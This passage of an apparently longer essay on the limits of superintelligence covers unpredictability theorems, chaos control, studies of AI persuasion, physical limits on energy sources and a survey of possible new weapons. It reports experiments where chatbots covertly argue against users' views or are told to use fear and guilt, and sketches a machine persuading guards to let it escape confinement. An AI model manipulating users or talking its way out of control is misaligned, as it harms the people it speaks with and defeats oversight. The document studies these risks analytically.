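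In practice people rarely randomise, and they do it badly without a device. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon at Bell Labs built simple machines that beat people at matching pennies by detecting patterns in their play. People who try to be random tend to switch between heads and tails too often. If someone switches 60 per cent of the time, a machine that always bets on a switch will win 60 per cent of rounds. Chance also has little appeal for most decisions. Brandt might toss a coin to choose between two cafés, but he is unlikely to toss one to decide whom to marry.

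### Opponents who learn about each other

Two players who choose their moves by tossing coins can't predict each other's moves, but each can correctly predict the other's odds. Foster and Young (2001) showed in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* that perfectly rational players may fail to learn even those odds.

In their version of matching pennies, B buys A an ice cream if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of crisps, depending on which player showed heads. A and B play every day, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

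Suppose at first that they care only about today's round. If A is sure that B will play tails, A plays tails. But if B is good at predicting A, she expects this and plays heads, so A's prediction was wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random. A strictly rational player does so only when she values both options exactly equally, because otherwise she takes the better one. If B thinks that A will play heads with probability 0.127, B's tastes would have to make her two options exactly equal at that probability, and tastes drawn from a continuous range have zero probability of doing so. So on any given day at least one of them is predicting badly.

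Foster and Young proved a similar result for players who plan ahead, whatever they believe at the start and however they learn. If the uncertainty about tastes is small enough, then for almost all possible tastes, at least one player will certainly never learn to predict the other. That player's average forecast error does not shrink to zero, even over endless rounds.

The theorem applies to perfectly rational players who learn only from each other's moves. Real people don't work out how much they want a milkshake to the last decimal place. A machine could also learn what B likes from her shopping records, or by asking her. Foster and Young note that an outside observer may see regularities that the players cannot use, such as stable long-run proportions of heads and tails. The result applies more to two superintelligences competing with each other than to one observing people.

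### A sequence that defeats any program

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether one method could learn to predict everything that follows a rule. He considered sequences of zeros and ones that a computer program can generate, and predictors that are also programs. He gave the predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and counted one as successful if it eventually stopped making mistakes.

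No program succeeds on every such sequence. For any predictor, a second program can generate a sequence that defeats it. The second program runs the predictor with no data and writes 0 if it predicts 1, or 1 if it predicts 0. It then gives the predictor the sequence so far, writes the opposite of the next prediction, and repeats. The sequence follows a definite rule, since a program generates it, but the predictor gets every digit wrong. If the predictor gives probabilities instead, the second program can write whichever digit the predictor gives the lower probability, and the predictor will do no better than chance. Like the contrary person, the second program needs access to the predictor.

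AIXI's method of prediction is exempt from this result only because no computer can run it. Legg measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. But he also proved that for any limit n, there is a predictor, only slightly more complex than n, that learns to predict every sequence of complexity up to n. A much simpler predictor can't do this, so a powerful general predictor has to be complex.

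If Brandt were a closed machine that ran a fixed program, a sufficiently complicated predictor could therefore eventually learn to predict him, though it might not know when it had made its last mistake. But weather, illness and other people keep affecting him, and the unlimited data Legg assumes would take more than one lifetime to collect. These are practical obstacles, and Legg's theorem does not itself show that any person is unpredictable. Much research on prediction has a more modest aim, which *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) describes as finding one rule that does as well in the long run as the best predictor in a chosen class, without knowing in advance which predictor that is.

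### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of human history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.

The second premise needs the most defence. Predicting the content of a discovery means making the discovery early. Anyone who had fully described the transistor in 1900 and explained why it worked would already have invented it. Popper also supported the premise with a more formal argument that no predictor can predict all its own future results. Takács traces this argument to articles from 1950, in which Popper drew on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains some statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it.

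But Popper's argument limits what a predictor can know about its own future discoveries, and a superintelligence might already know things that humans haven't discovered. If it had found a proof that mathematicians were still looking for, it could foresee what they might find. It could also make general forecasts, such as that someone will solve a problem within five years, without knowing the solution. The argument is stronger when people's behaviour depends on the machine's own inventions. If the machine will discover a new drug next year, it can't know today which drug that will be, so it can't know in detail what doctors will then prescribe.

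### How many exceptions there are

The claim that an AI system could anticipate all human behaviour is false as stated. If quantum events are random, a voter can refute it by letting a quantum device choose his vote, because no machine could know the result in advance. It is also logically impossible to correctly tell someone what they will do if they always do the opposite of what they are told. There is no such proof that a machine can't predict an ordinary choice by someone who doesn't know about the prediction and has far less computing power than the machine.

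A few exceptions of this kind need not make society as a whole less predictable. Suppose one in a thousand of ten million voters used a quantum device to choose between two parties. Each of these 10,000 votes would be impossible to foresee, but the standard deviation of their total for either party would be √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 50 votes. However, thousands of lives might depend on a single exception, such as a general who used the same device to choose where to attack. People have the most reason to make themselves unpredictable when they face an opponent who would benefit from predicting them.

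## Influencing people without predicting them exactly

Prediction means saying what someone will do, while control means bringing about the outcome one wants. Control is possible without prediction. If a general uses a quantum device to choose which city to attack, an enemy who has already destroyed his fuel depots doesn't need to predict the choice. Prediction is also possible without control, since astronomers can say when a comet will return but cannot delay it.

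### Feedback

An agent can use feedback to control something it predicts badly. It acts, observes the result, corrects the error and repeats. A thermostat keeps a room close to 20 degrees by turning the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, without forecasting the weather or when someone will leave a window open. This works only if the thermometer is in the right room and the heater can produce heat faster than it escapes through the window.

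A chess player with a king and queen against a lone king can force checkmate within ten moves. She doesn't know where the other king will go, but she has a good answer to every move it can make. Choosing moves at random doesn't help her opponent, because she sees each move before she answers it. Tossing a coin does protect a player in matching pennies, where both players choose at the same time.

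She still has to foresee what each of her moves would allow. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that no agent can control more than it can predict. This is roughly true of each step, but an agent may need to predict only as far ahead as its next correction.

### Steering a chaotic system

Another commenter on the same essay proposed calling chaotic systems "steerable systems", because a small push at the right moment should have a large effect later. The commenter claimed that anyone who can influence such a system even slightly, and can measure and model it precisely enough, can largely control it as far into the future as they like.

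A method published by Ott, Grebogi and Yorke in 1990 does something similar. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating patterns, all of them unstable. A controller chooses one and keeps the system in it with small, well-timed adjustments. Chaos can help, because the same adjustments would hardly change a system already settled into a stable pattern.

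Suppose a quantity x, between 0 and 1, changes every day according to the rule

x_next = r × x × (1 − x),

where r is normally 4. If x is exactly 0.75 it stays there, but near that value any deviation roughly doubles each day. From 0.76, x goes to 0.730, then 0.789, then 0.666. If the controller raises r to 4.107 on the first day, x goes from 0.76 to 0.749 instead, and a much smaller adjustment the next day brings it within a ten-thousandth of 0.75.

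Without corrections, an error of 0.001 in measuring x would make the forecast useless in little more than a week. If the controller corrects x every day, the same error leaves x about 0.002 from the target, however long the process continues, so the controller never needs to know where x would have gone by itself in a month.

However, the method's small adjustments work only near the target. From 0.1, the controller would have to more than double r to reach 0.75 in one step. *Existence of Unpredictable Solutions and Chaos* (2016), which applies the method to almost the same rule, has the controller wait until the system comes close enough on its own. *Targetability of chaotic sets with small parameter perturbations* (2010) proves that small adjustments can also steer a chaotic system to any state near its usual range. The proof requires, roughly, that the available controls can together push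 the system in every direction.

All this mathematics assumes known equations, and nobody has the equations for Brandt. Other commenters on Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that steering a chaotic system requires continued contact, because errors grow again when the corrections stop. In the example, a deviation of 0.002 would exceed 0.2 after a week. One commenter concluded that if chaos in the mind prevents lasting manipulation, "a nature retreat" would be enough to undo it. That is probably too optimistic, since people have stable beliefs and habits as well as chaotic neurons.

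The second difficulty is that other agents, even much less intelligent ones, can cancel an agent's influence if they observe and correct more often. Brandt's sister, who sees him every day, might undo the work of a machine that speaks to him once a month, unless the machine first turned him against her.

### Experiments on persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. When the model was instructed only to be as persuasive as possible, participants ended up 8.3 points closer to its position than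 a control group.

| Change to the AI system | Extra effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of similar size but with different final training | 3.5 |

The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for models that commercial developers had already refined.

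The small effect of personal information is surprising, because popular accounts usually assume that AI manipulation works by using knowledge of the victim. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, did find a large effect. They had 900 people debate a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. When GPT-4 had facts such as the participant's age, education and politics, the odds of greater agreement with it were 81 per cent higher than with a human opponent who lacked such facts. When GPT-4 lacked them too, the odds were 22 per cent higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Having the same information did not measurably help human debaters.

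The margin of error on the 81 per cent ran from 26 to 161 per cent, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant on the topics people felt most strongly about. GPT-4 was also told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not win by supplying more facts, and tailoring may matter more in such short exchanges. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Overall, the evidence suggests that tailoring has a small effect.

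The amount of information seems to matter much more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included world champion debaters, who helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
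|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word message, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variance in average persuasiveness. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

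So these systems persuade largely by saying a great deal, quickly, to everyone. That requires little knowledge of how a particular listener will respond.

### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion is useful to a manipulator only if it leads to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Of eight strategies, arguing with facts changed opinions on the petition's subject the most but produced the fewest signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

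AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But a request to donate part of a small bonus is easy to agree to. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not clearly beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests remains largely untested.

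These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the change in opinion remained after a month. In the contest with experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

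### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the persuasive conversation. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to wait for them to raise the subject or raise it itself. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this kind of secret persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants got a version with secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally.

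Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations among some participants who had previously used the unmodified chatbot. The researchers estimated that these shifts equalled 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no vote, though the 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

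One reason for the difference is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of participants never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Rarity doesn't explain the whole difference, because participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably also much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

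Users also rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A more forceful version might have persuaded more people, but it would have been easier to detect.

### An average and a particular person

None of these results shows that AI can control a chosen individual. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. The 89 per cent figure for the number of claims has the same limitation, because it compares averages for whole groups and can't be used to predict whether Brandt would change his mind.

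Effects in standard deviations can be converted into a rough measure of how much they reveal about individuals. If opinions follow a bell curve and persuasion moves the whole curve by d standard deviations, then a randomly chosen person who heard the argument will favour it more than a randomly chosen person who did not with probability

P = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With no effect, P is 50 per cent. For the open conversation about basic income it is 60 per cent, and for the eight weeks of secret persuasion it is 51.

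In the contest with experts, 48 per cent of the people who initially opposed the AI's position supported it after the conversation, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. That is a high rate for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, but someone who needed one particular opponent's support would still have failed slightly more often than not.

### Are people easy to manipulate?

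One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay wrote that "Humans are very hackable and easy to manipulate", and that limits on prediction would therefore not protect anyone from a sufficiently clever machine. Experiments partly support this. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that in experiments by Lin and colleagues before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, people changed their minds even when they knew what the machine was trying to do. Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) reports that the conversations with chatbots moved support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

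Nobody has found the kind of reliable trick that the word "hackable" implies. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In some conversations they gave the model only a hidden goal, and in others they also told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. In conversations about public policy, these instructions raised the share of replies containing such techniques from 9 to 30 per cent but did not significantly change participants' beliefs or actions. The instructions had some effect in conversations about investments and health supplements, and results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. A law against manipulative techniques might therefore miss much of the most effective persuasion.

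People also resist persuasion when they distrust the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found this when ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. People's strongest defence may be to end the conversation or never start it, but paid study participants have little reason to do either.

The experiments can't show how far manipulation could go. Researchers can't ethically threaten people, ruin their friendships or cause them serious harm, but a hostile machine would have no such restriction. The models they tested were also far from superintelligent. People are clearly easier to influence than their confidence in their own opinions suggests, but the evidence does not show that a machine could control anyone just by talking to them for long enough.

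### How much of the danger remains

A machine that stays in contact with people, sees what they do and can try again may succeed in influencing them even if the R² of its predictions is well below 1. Influencing large groups requires even less foresight. A shift of one percentage point among ten million voters is 100,000 votes, and whoever causes it doesn't need to know which voters changed their minds. Velez and colleagues' experiment suggests that even this would be hard to achieve secretly through chatbots, but the difficulty was in reaching and persuading people, which better forecasts of their behaviour would not necessarily have solved.

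A machine that needs one person's help may be able to choose whom to ask. Suppose any one of twenty guards could let it out of a secure building, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of agreeing. The machine can't predict which guard will agree, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. This assumes it can ask all twenty. If the first guard to refuse reports the conversation and the others stop talking to the machine, the chance falls to 5 per cent.

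## What physics allows new energy sources and weapons to do

Even an AI system that could persuade anyone could build only what physics permits. The limits on energy sources are well known and mostly easy to calculate. They restrict weapons much less, because a weapon can do enormous harm with very little energy.

The phrase "new energy source" can mean a new physical process, as nuclear fission was in 1938, when chemists in Berlin found that uranium nuclei could split. It can also mean a known process that someone has made practical. The French physicist Edmond Becquerel discovered in 1839 that light can produce an electric current, but solar power was too expensive for most uses until recently. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976. Solar power supplied 8.7 per cent of the world's electricity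 in 2025, almost as much as nuclear power (Energy Institute, *Statistical Review of World Energy*, 2026). Altman's prediction about fusion also concerns making a known process practical.

Finally, people sometimes call a better engine or battery a new energy source, although it only converts or stores energy from elsewhere. Such inventions can still matter a great deal. According to the foreword to the Energy Institute's review, an estimated two thirds of the world's energy supply ends up as waste heat. An electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a comparable combustion car.

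### How much energy a fuel can release

Einstein's formula E = mc² sets the upper limit for any fuel. When a process releases energy, its products weigh slightly less than the ingredients did, and the energy released (E) equals the lost mass (m) times the square of the speed of light (c). One kilogram of completely converted matter would release 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. The world's energy supply in 2025 was just over 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10²⁰ joules, by the Energy Institute's figures. The mass that contains this much energy is

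m = E/c² = (6 × 10²⁰) / (9 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6,700 kg.

So 6.7 tonnes of matter, about the weight of a large elephant, would supply the world's energy for a year if someone could convert all of it. The table compares this with other processes, assuming none of the released energy is wasted.

| Process | Share of mass released as energy | Fuel for a year of world energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Burning diesel | 0.00000005% | 13 billion tonnes |
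| Fission of uranium-235 | 0.09% | 7,400 tonnes |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 0.38% | 1,800 tonnes |
| Fusion of hydrogen into helium, as in the sun | 0.71% | 940 tonnes |
| Matter falling into a black hole | 5.7% to 42% | 120 to 16 tonnes |
| Complete conversion | 100% | 6.7 tonnes |

The diesel figure, 5 parts in 10 billion, matches the one the physicist Max Tegmark gives in *Our Next Billion Years*. It counts only the fuel's mass, and including the oxygen that burns with it would reduce the share by more than three quarters. The nuclear figures are easiest to check in electron volts, a unit of energy small enough for single particles. A uranium-235 nucleus releases about 200 million electron volts when it splits, out of 219 billion contained in its mass. Deuterium and tritium, the heavy forms of hydrogen that most planned fusion plants would use, release 17.6 million out of 4.69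 billion. For black holes, the lower figure applies to one that doesn't spin and the upper figure to one spinning as fast as possible.

Uranium fission releases nearly two million times as much energy per kilogram as burning diesel. No future fuel can improve on uranium by that much, because converting mass entirely into energy would release only about 1,100 times as much energy per kilogram as uranium fission, and 140 times as much as hydrogen fusion.

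Fission and fusion release less than 1 per cent of their fuel's mass as energy because they only rearrange protons and neutrons into more tightly bound nuclei. The total number of protons and neutrons stays the same, and they keep nearly all the mass. Even a reactor that turned hydrogen entirely into iron, whose most common form has the least mass per proton or neutron of any nucleus, would release only 0.9 per cent. A superintelligence could not find a better nuclear fuel by searching through more combinations, since physicists have already measured the masses of the stable nuclei.

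Exceeding 0.9 per cent requires something much more exotic, such as a black hole, and the nearest known one is more than a thousand light years away. Tegmark also imagines a "sphaelerizer", an engine that would compress ordinary matter to a couple of quadrillion degrees. Standard theory predicts that quarks, the components of protons and neutrons, can turn into electrons and related particles at that temperature, although nobody has observed this in a laboratory. The engine could then convert nearly all of its fuel into energy. But each particle would have to carry more than a hundred times the energy in a proton's mass, so by a rough calculation the engine would have to recover about 99 per cent of the energy used for heating and compression to break even.

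### Why antimatter is a battery

Antimatter also allows complete conversion of mass into energy, because a particle and its antiparticle destroy each other when they meet. But it stores energy rather than supplying it. *Angels and Demons*, a page by the European particle physics laboratory CERN that answers questions about Dan Brown's thriller, explains that there is no natural stock of antimatter to collect, so every antiparticle has to be made.

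Making antimatter also creates an equal amount of ordinary matter, so even a perfectly efficient factory would need the energy equivalent of a whole gram of mass to produce half a gram of antimatter. When that half gram meets half a gram of ordinary matter, it releases the same amount of energy, with no net energy gain.

Real production is far less efficient. CERN makes antiprotons by firing protons at a block of metal, and most of the energy goes into other particles or into antiprotons that fly off in the wrong direction. CERN estimated that at most a ten-billionth of the invested energy could be recovered. CERN's *Antimatter* puts the energy in a year's output of antiprotons at about 500 joules, enough to light a 100-watt bulb for five seconds.

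Technical progress can improve these figures. heise online's *10 Years Ago Still Science Fiction* reports that one CERN experiment now makes 15,000 atoms of antihydrogen in a night, eight times as fast as before. A superintelligence might find a method billions of times more efficient than today's. Even then, antimatter would at best be a perfect battery, which might be excellent for a spacecraft but could not add to the world's energy supply. Only a natural deposit of antimatter could do that, and astronomers have never found one.

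### Limits that apply to every design

The argument about antimatter is an application of the conservation of energy, which says that no machine can give out more energy than it takes in or already contains. The second law of thermodynamics adds a further restriction. The sea holds a vast amount of heat, and a ship that could turn this heat into motion would never need fuel. Such a ship would not violate the conservation of energy, but it could not work, because a heat engine must pass some of its heat on to something colder. The largest share of the heat that it can turn into useful work is

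1 − T_cold/T_hot,

where both temperatures are in kelvin, measured from absolute zero. A power station with steam at 873 kelvin (600 °C) and cooling water at 300 kelvin (27 °C) can convert at most 66 per cent. If everything is at the temperature of the sea, the share is zero.

A better designer might find materials that withstand hotter steam, or avoid using a heat engine at all, as solar panels do. But no designer could make an engine running between those two temperatures convert more than 66 per cent of its heat into work. These laws apply to every possible machine, so an engineer can reject a design for perpetual motion without finding the mistake in it.

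People use only about 0.01 per cent as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, so a shortage of energy is not the main obstacle to using more. They calculate that the sunlight on less than 2 per cent of the oceans could supply a hundred times today's consumption. This seems optimistic, since each square metre would have to deliver an average of about 260 watts, day and night. Present panels average perhaps 50 watts in sunny places, and at that rate they would have to cover about a tenth of the oceans. Solar farms in space could in principle supply more than a billion times today's consumption.

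On Earth, waste heat would become a problem long before fusion fuel ran out. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. The temperature at which it radiates rises with the fourth root of the power it radiates. Suppose fusion plants produced half as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun, or about 3,000 times today's energy use. The radiating temperature would rise from 255 kelvin to 255 × 1.5^¼, or 282 kelvin, a warming of 27 degrees. MacAskill and Moorhouse get about 25 degrees for a similar case. A hundredfold increase in energy use would add about one degree, before any feedback from melting ice or water vapour. Solar panels on the ground largely avoid this problem, because most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the Earth anyway.

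### How much physics is left to discover

These limits could be wrong if physicists have overlooked a process that a superintelligence might discover. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that physicists already know all the basic laws that matter under everyday conditions. But he cites dark matter as proof that physics is far from finished.

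Carroll's argument relies on effective field theories, which describe particles accurately up to some energy even if no one knows what happens above it. His Core Theory combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for weak fields. Experiments have tested it up to about 10¹¹ electron volts per particle. Chemical reactions involve a few electron volts, and nuclear reactions like those in the sun involve 10⁸ or less. Carroll sets the boundary of everyday life at 10⁹ electron volts, about a hundredth of the tested energy.

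Physicists have been overconfident before, but Carroll argues that an effective field theory specifies the range of energies in which it should hold, provided that a few basic principles, such as quantum mechanics and relativity, are correct. Newton's theory of gravity also passed every test for a long time, but nothing in it indicated whether it would fail for strong gravity, weak gravity, high speeds or some other condition.

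Within that framework, the Core Theory could be wrong about everyday matter only if known particles behave differently from what it predicts, or if unknown particles or forces affect that matter.

Unexpected behaviour by known particles should be very small at low energies. If E is the energy of a process and Λ is the energy up to which experiments have tested the theory, a typical correction shrinks with the square of E/Λ. For the fusion of deuterium and tritium, this is

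(1.8 × 10⁷ / 10¹¹)² ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸,

or 3 parts in 100 million. An effect of that size would not noticeably change the output of a power station.

Collider experiments strongly limit the possibilities for unknown particles. If a new particle interacts with electrons, physicists should be able to create it by colliding electrons with their antiparticles. The Large Electron–Positron Collider at CERN could detect such particles indirectly. Physicists inferred 2.984 kinds of neutrino from its data, with a margin of error of 0.008, and three kinds are already known. This rules out another fairly light particle that interacts with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos themselves interact so weakly that, of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, perhaps one interacts with an atom in the body.

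Heavier particles could have escaped detection, but they would have to be rare, or astronomers would have noticed their gravity. Particles with a mass of 10¹¹ electron volts could number no more than about three per litre of space in the solar system. Experiments have shown that any new force acting over a millimetre or more must be less than a thousandth as strong as gravity, which is negligible between objects the size of people.

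Carroll thinks the pion, a short-lived particle discovered in 1947, was arguably the last discovery in fundamental physics to be used in technology. Since then, engineers have found cleverer ways to use particles and forces that were already known. Even quantum computers rely on laws that physicists have known for well over half a century.

Carroll admits that his argument is not a proof. The basic principles might fail in some way nobody has tested. For example, a force might depend on how all the particles in an object are arranged, so that the same particles would produce it in a brain but not in a melon. He sees little reason to believe in such a force.

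Carroll's argument has a more important gap when applied to superintelligence. It covers the conditions people normally meet, but a machine could deliberately create unusual ones, and it might also collect particles too rare to affect everyday life. Some unconfirmed theories predict heavy magnetic particles, called monopoles, that would make protons decay on contact. A supply of monopoles could in principle convert almost all the mass of ordinary matter into energy. Nobody has found one, but Carroll's limits on rare particles do not exclude them.

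Unknown physics could therefore add processes at extreme energies, near black holes or with very rare particles, but it could not change the results of past experiments. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, yet the two make almost the same prediction for a falling apple. A future theory would likewise have to agree with the present one about the energy released by burning diesel and splitting uranium. Even monopoles would not yield more than the 100 per cent in the last row of the table.

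### Known laws and unknown designs

Knowing the laws of physics does not reveal everything that people could build with them. Someone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and still lose every game for years. Carroll himself says that understanding particles hardly helps with understanding psychology or economics.

Even small objects have an enormous number of possible designs. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and living things commonly use 20 kinds. There are 20¹⁰⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids, or about 10¹³⁰, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of these chains would be useless, but nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them. A system that was better at guessing which ones would work could discover a great deal without any new physics.

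Such discoveries can also surprise physicists. In 1986, researchers found that certain ceramics conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than most experts had thought possible, even though the laws governing the electrons in these ceramics had been known for about sixty years. A superintelligence might find many more such surprises, including better solar cells, batteries and magnets for fusion plants, though people or machines would still need time to build and test them. These inventions could transform the energy supply without coming anywhere near the limits in the table.

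### Weapons that need little energy

Energy is a reasonable measure of a bomb's power. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that nuclear weapons increased the destructive power of the world's explosives ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. Energy per kilogram of fuel can't increase that much again, because even converting all of the fuel's mass into energy would yield less than 300 times as much as fusing deuterium and tritium. An antimatter bomb is theoretically possible, but CERN calculated that making enough antimatter to match a typical hydrogen bomb would take billions of years at its rate of production. CERN also remarked that the public expects an antimatter bomb even though scientists know it is impracticable, while the atomic bomb astonished the public even though scientists had known for years that it was possible.

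Many other weapons can do great harm with little energy of their own. A virus multiplies using energy and materials from its victims' cells. The Black Death, a bacterial disease, killed between a third and a half of Europe's population. One case would become more than eight billion after 33 doublings, although immunity, distance and changes in behaviour slow real epidemics. A cyber attack can be a few thousand lines of code that do damage through the power stations or hospital computers the attacker takes control of.

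Accuracy can also replace explosive power. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview about the war in Ukraine, reports that Ukrainian forces have hit their targets more than 80 per cent of the time with cheap precision weapons. If one unguided shell in fifty hit its target, a figure invented for comparison, a weapon that hits four times in five would score as many hits on average as forty unguided shells.

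Conservation of energy therefore puts no useful upper limit on the harm a new weapon could do. The limits on these weapons come from biology, the defences they meet and the number of flaws in the software they attack. Some of those limits depend on what defenders do. The AI systems that found security holes in Linux also drafted repairs, and attackers can't use a hole once someone has repaired it.

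### A list of possible new weapons

Known physics allows all four of MacAskill and Moorhouse's candidates, from engineered pathogens to atomically precise manufacturing, but some still require more invention than others.

MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that people could make pathogens much worse than any that have occurred naturally. They think a single release could kill most people on Earth if nobody had prepared for it. They also expect technological progress to reduce the expertise and money needed for such an attack. As defences, they recommend stocks of protective equipment, ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, and systems for detecting new diseases early. None of these requires predicting exactly which pathogen an attacker would use.

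For drones, they calculate that one lethal, insect-sized machine for every person on Earth could fit inside a large aircraft hangar. They give the volume of a 4 × 4 × 2 centimetre space as 16 cubic centimetres, but it is 32, so about eight billion drones would fill the hangar completely. The conclusion that such a force would be easy to hide still roughly holds. But getting each drone to a particular person is much harder than storing eight billion of them, and a very small machine can't carry much energy for the journey.

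Building larger nuclear arsenals would require almost no new science. If robots could build factories that built more robots, industry might grow many times over, and a government could use part of it to make warheads. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely with today's arsenals but much more likely with far larger ones. Some climate scientists think today's arsenals are already large enough to cause one.

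Atomically precise manufacturing is the most speculative of the four. In its ideal form, it would work like a printer that could assemble almost any stable arrangement of atoms, including medicines, computer chips and weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins from instructions in DNA. This proves that some manufacturing of this kind is possible. But cells make a limited range of materials, in water and under rather special conditions, so they don't show that a general-purpose version would work.

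An overview of AI misuse from the Center on Long-Term Risk has a similar list that also includes weapons in space. Defensive inventions can be dangerous too. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country with an effective defence against nuclear missiles could attack without fearing retaliation, and a rival that saw this coming might attack first.

### Wonder weapons

Mitre (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, told a United States Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that the first problem is that a "wonder weapon" might emerge and suddenly give one country a decisive advantage. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's computers that it allows a "splendid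 first cyber strike", after which the enemy cannot strike back with a cyber attack of its own. He warned that such an advantage could upset the military balance, spread dangerous capabilities to others and speed up the technological race.

Mitre says only that AGI might make this possible, and the standard he sets is very high. If the enemy has 100 separate systems for launching cyber attacks, and a first strike has an independent 99 per cent chance of disabling each one, the chance of disabling all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A flaw shared by all the systems would make the attacker's task much easier. But even a perfect strike of this kind would not by itself destroy the enemy's submarines or missiles.

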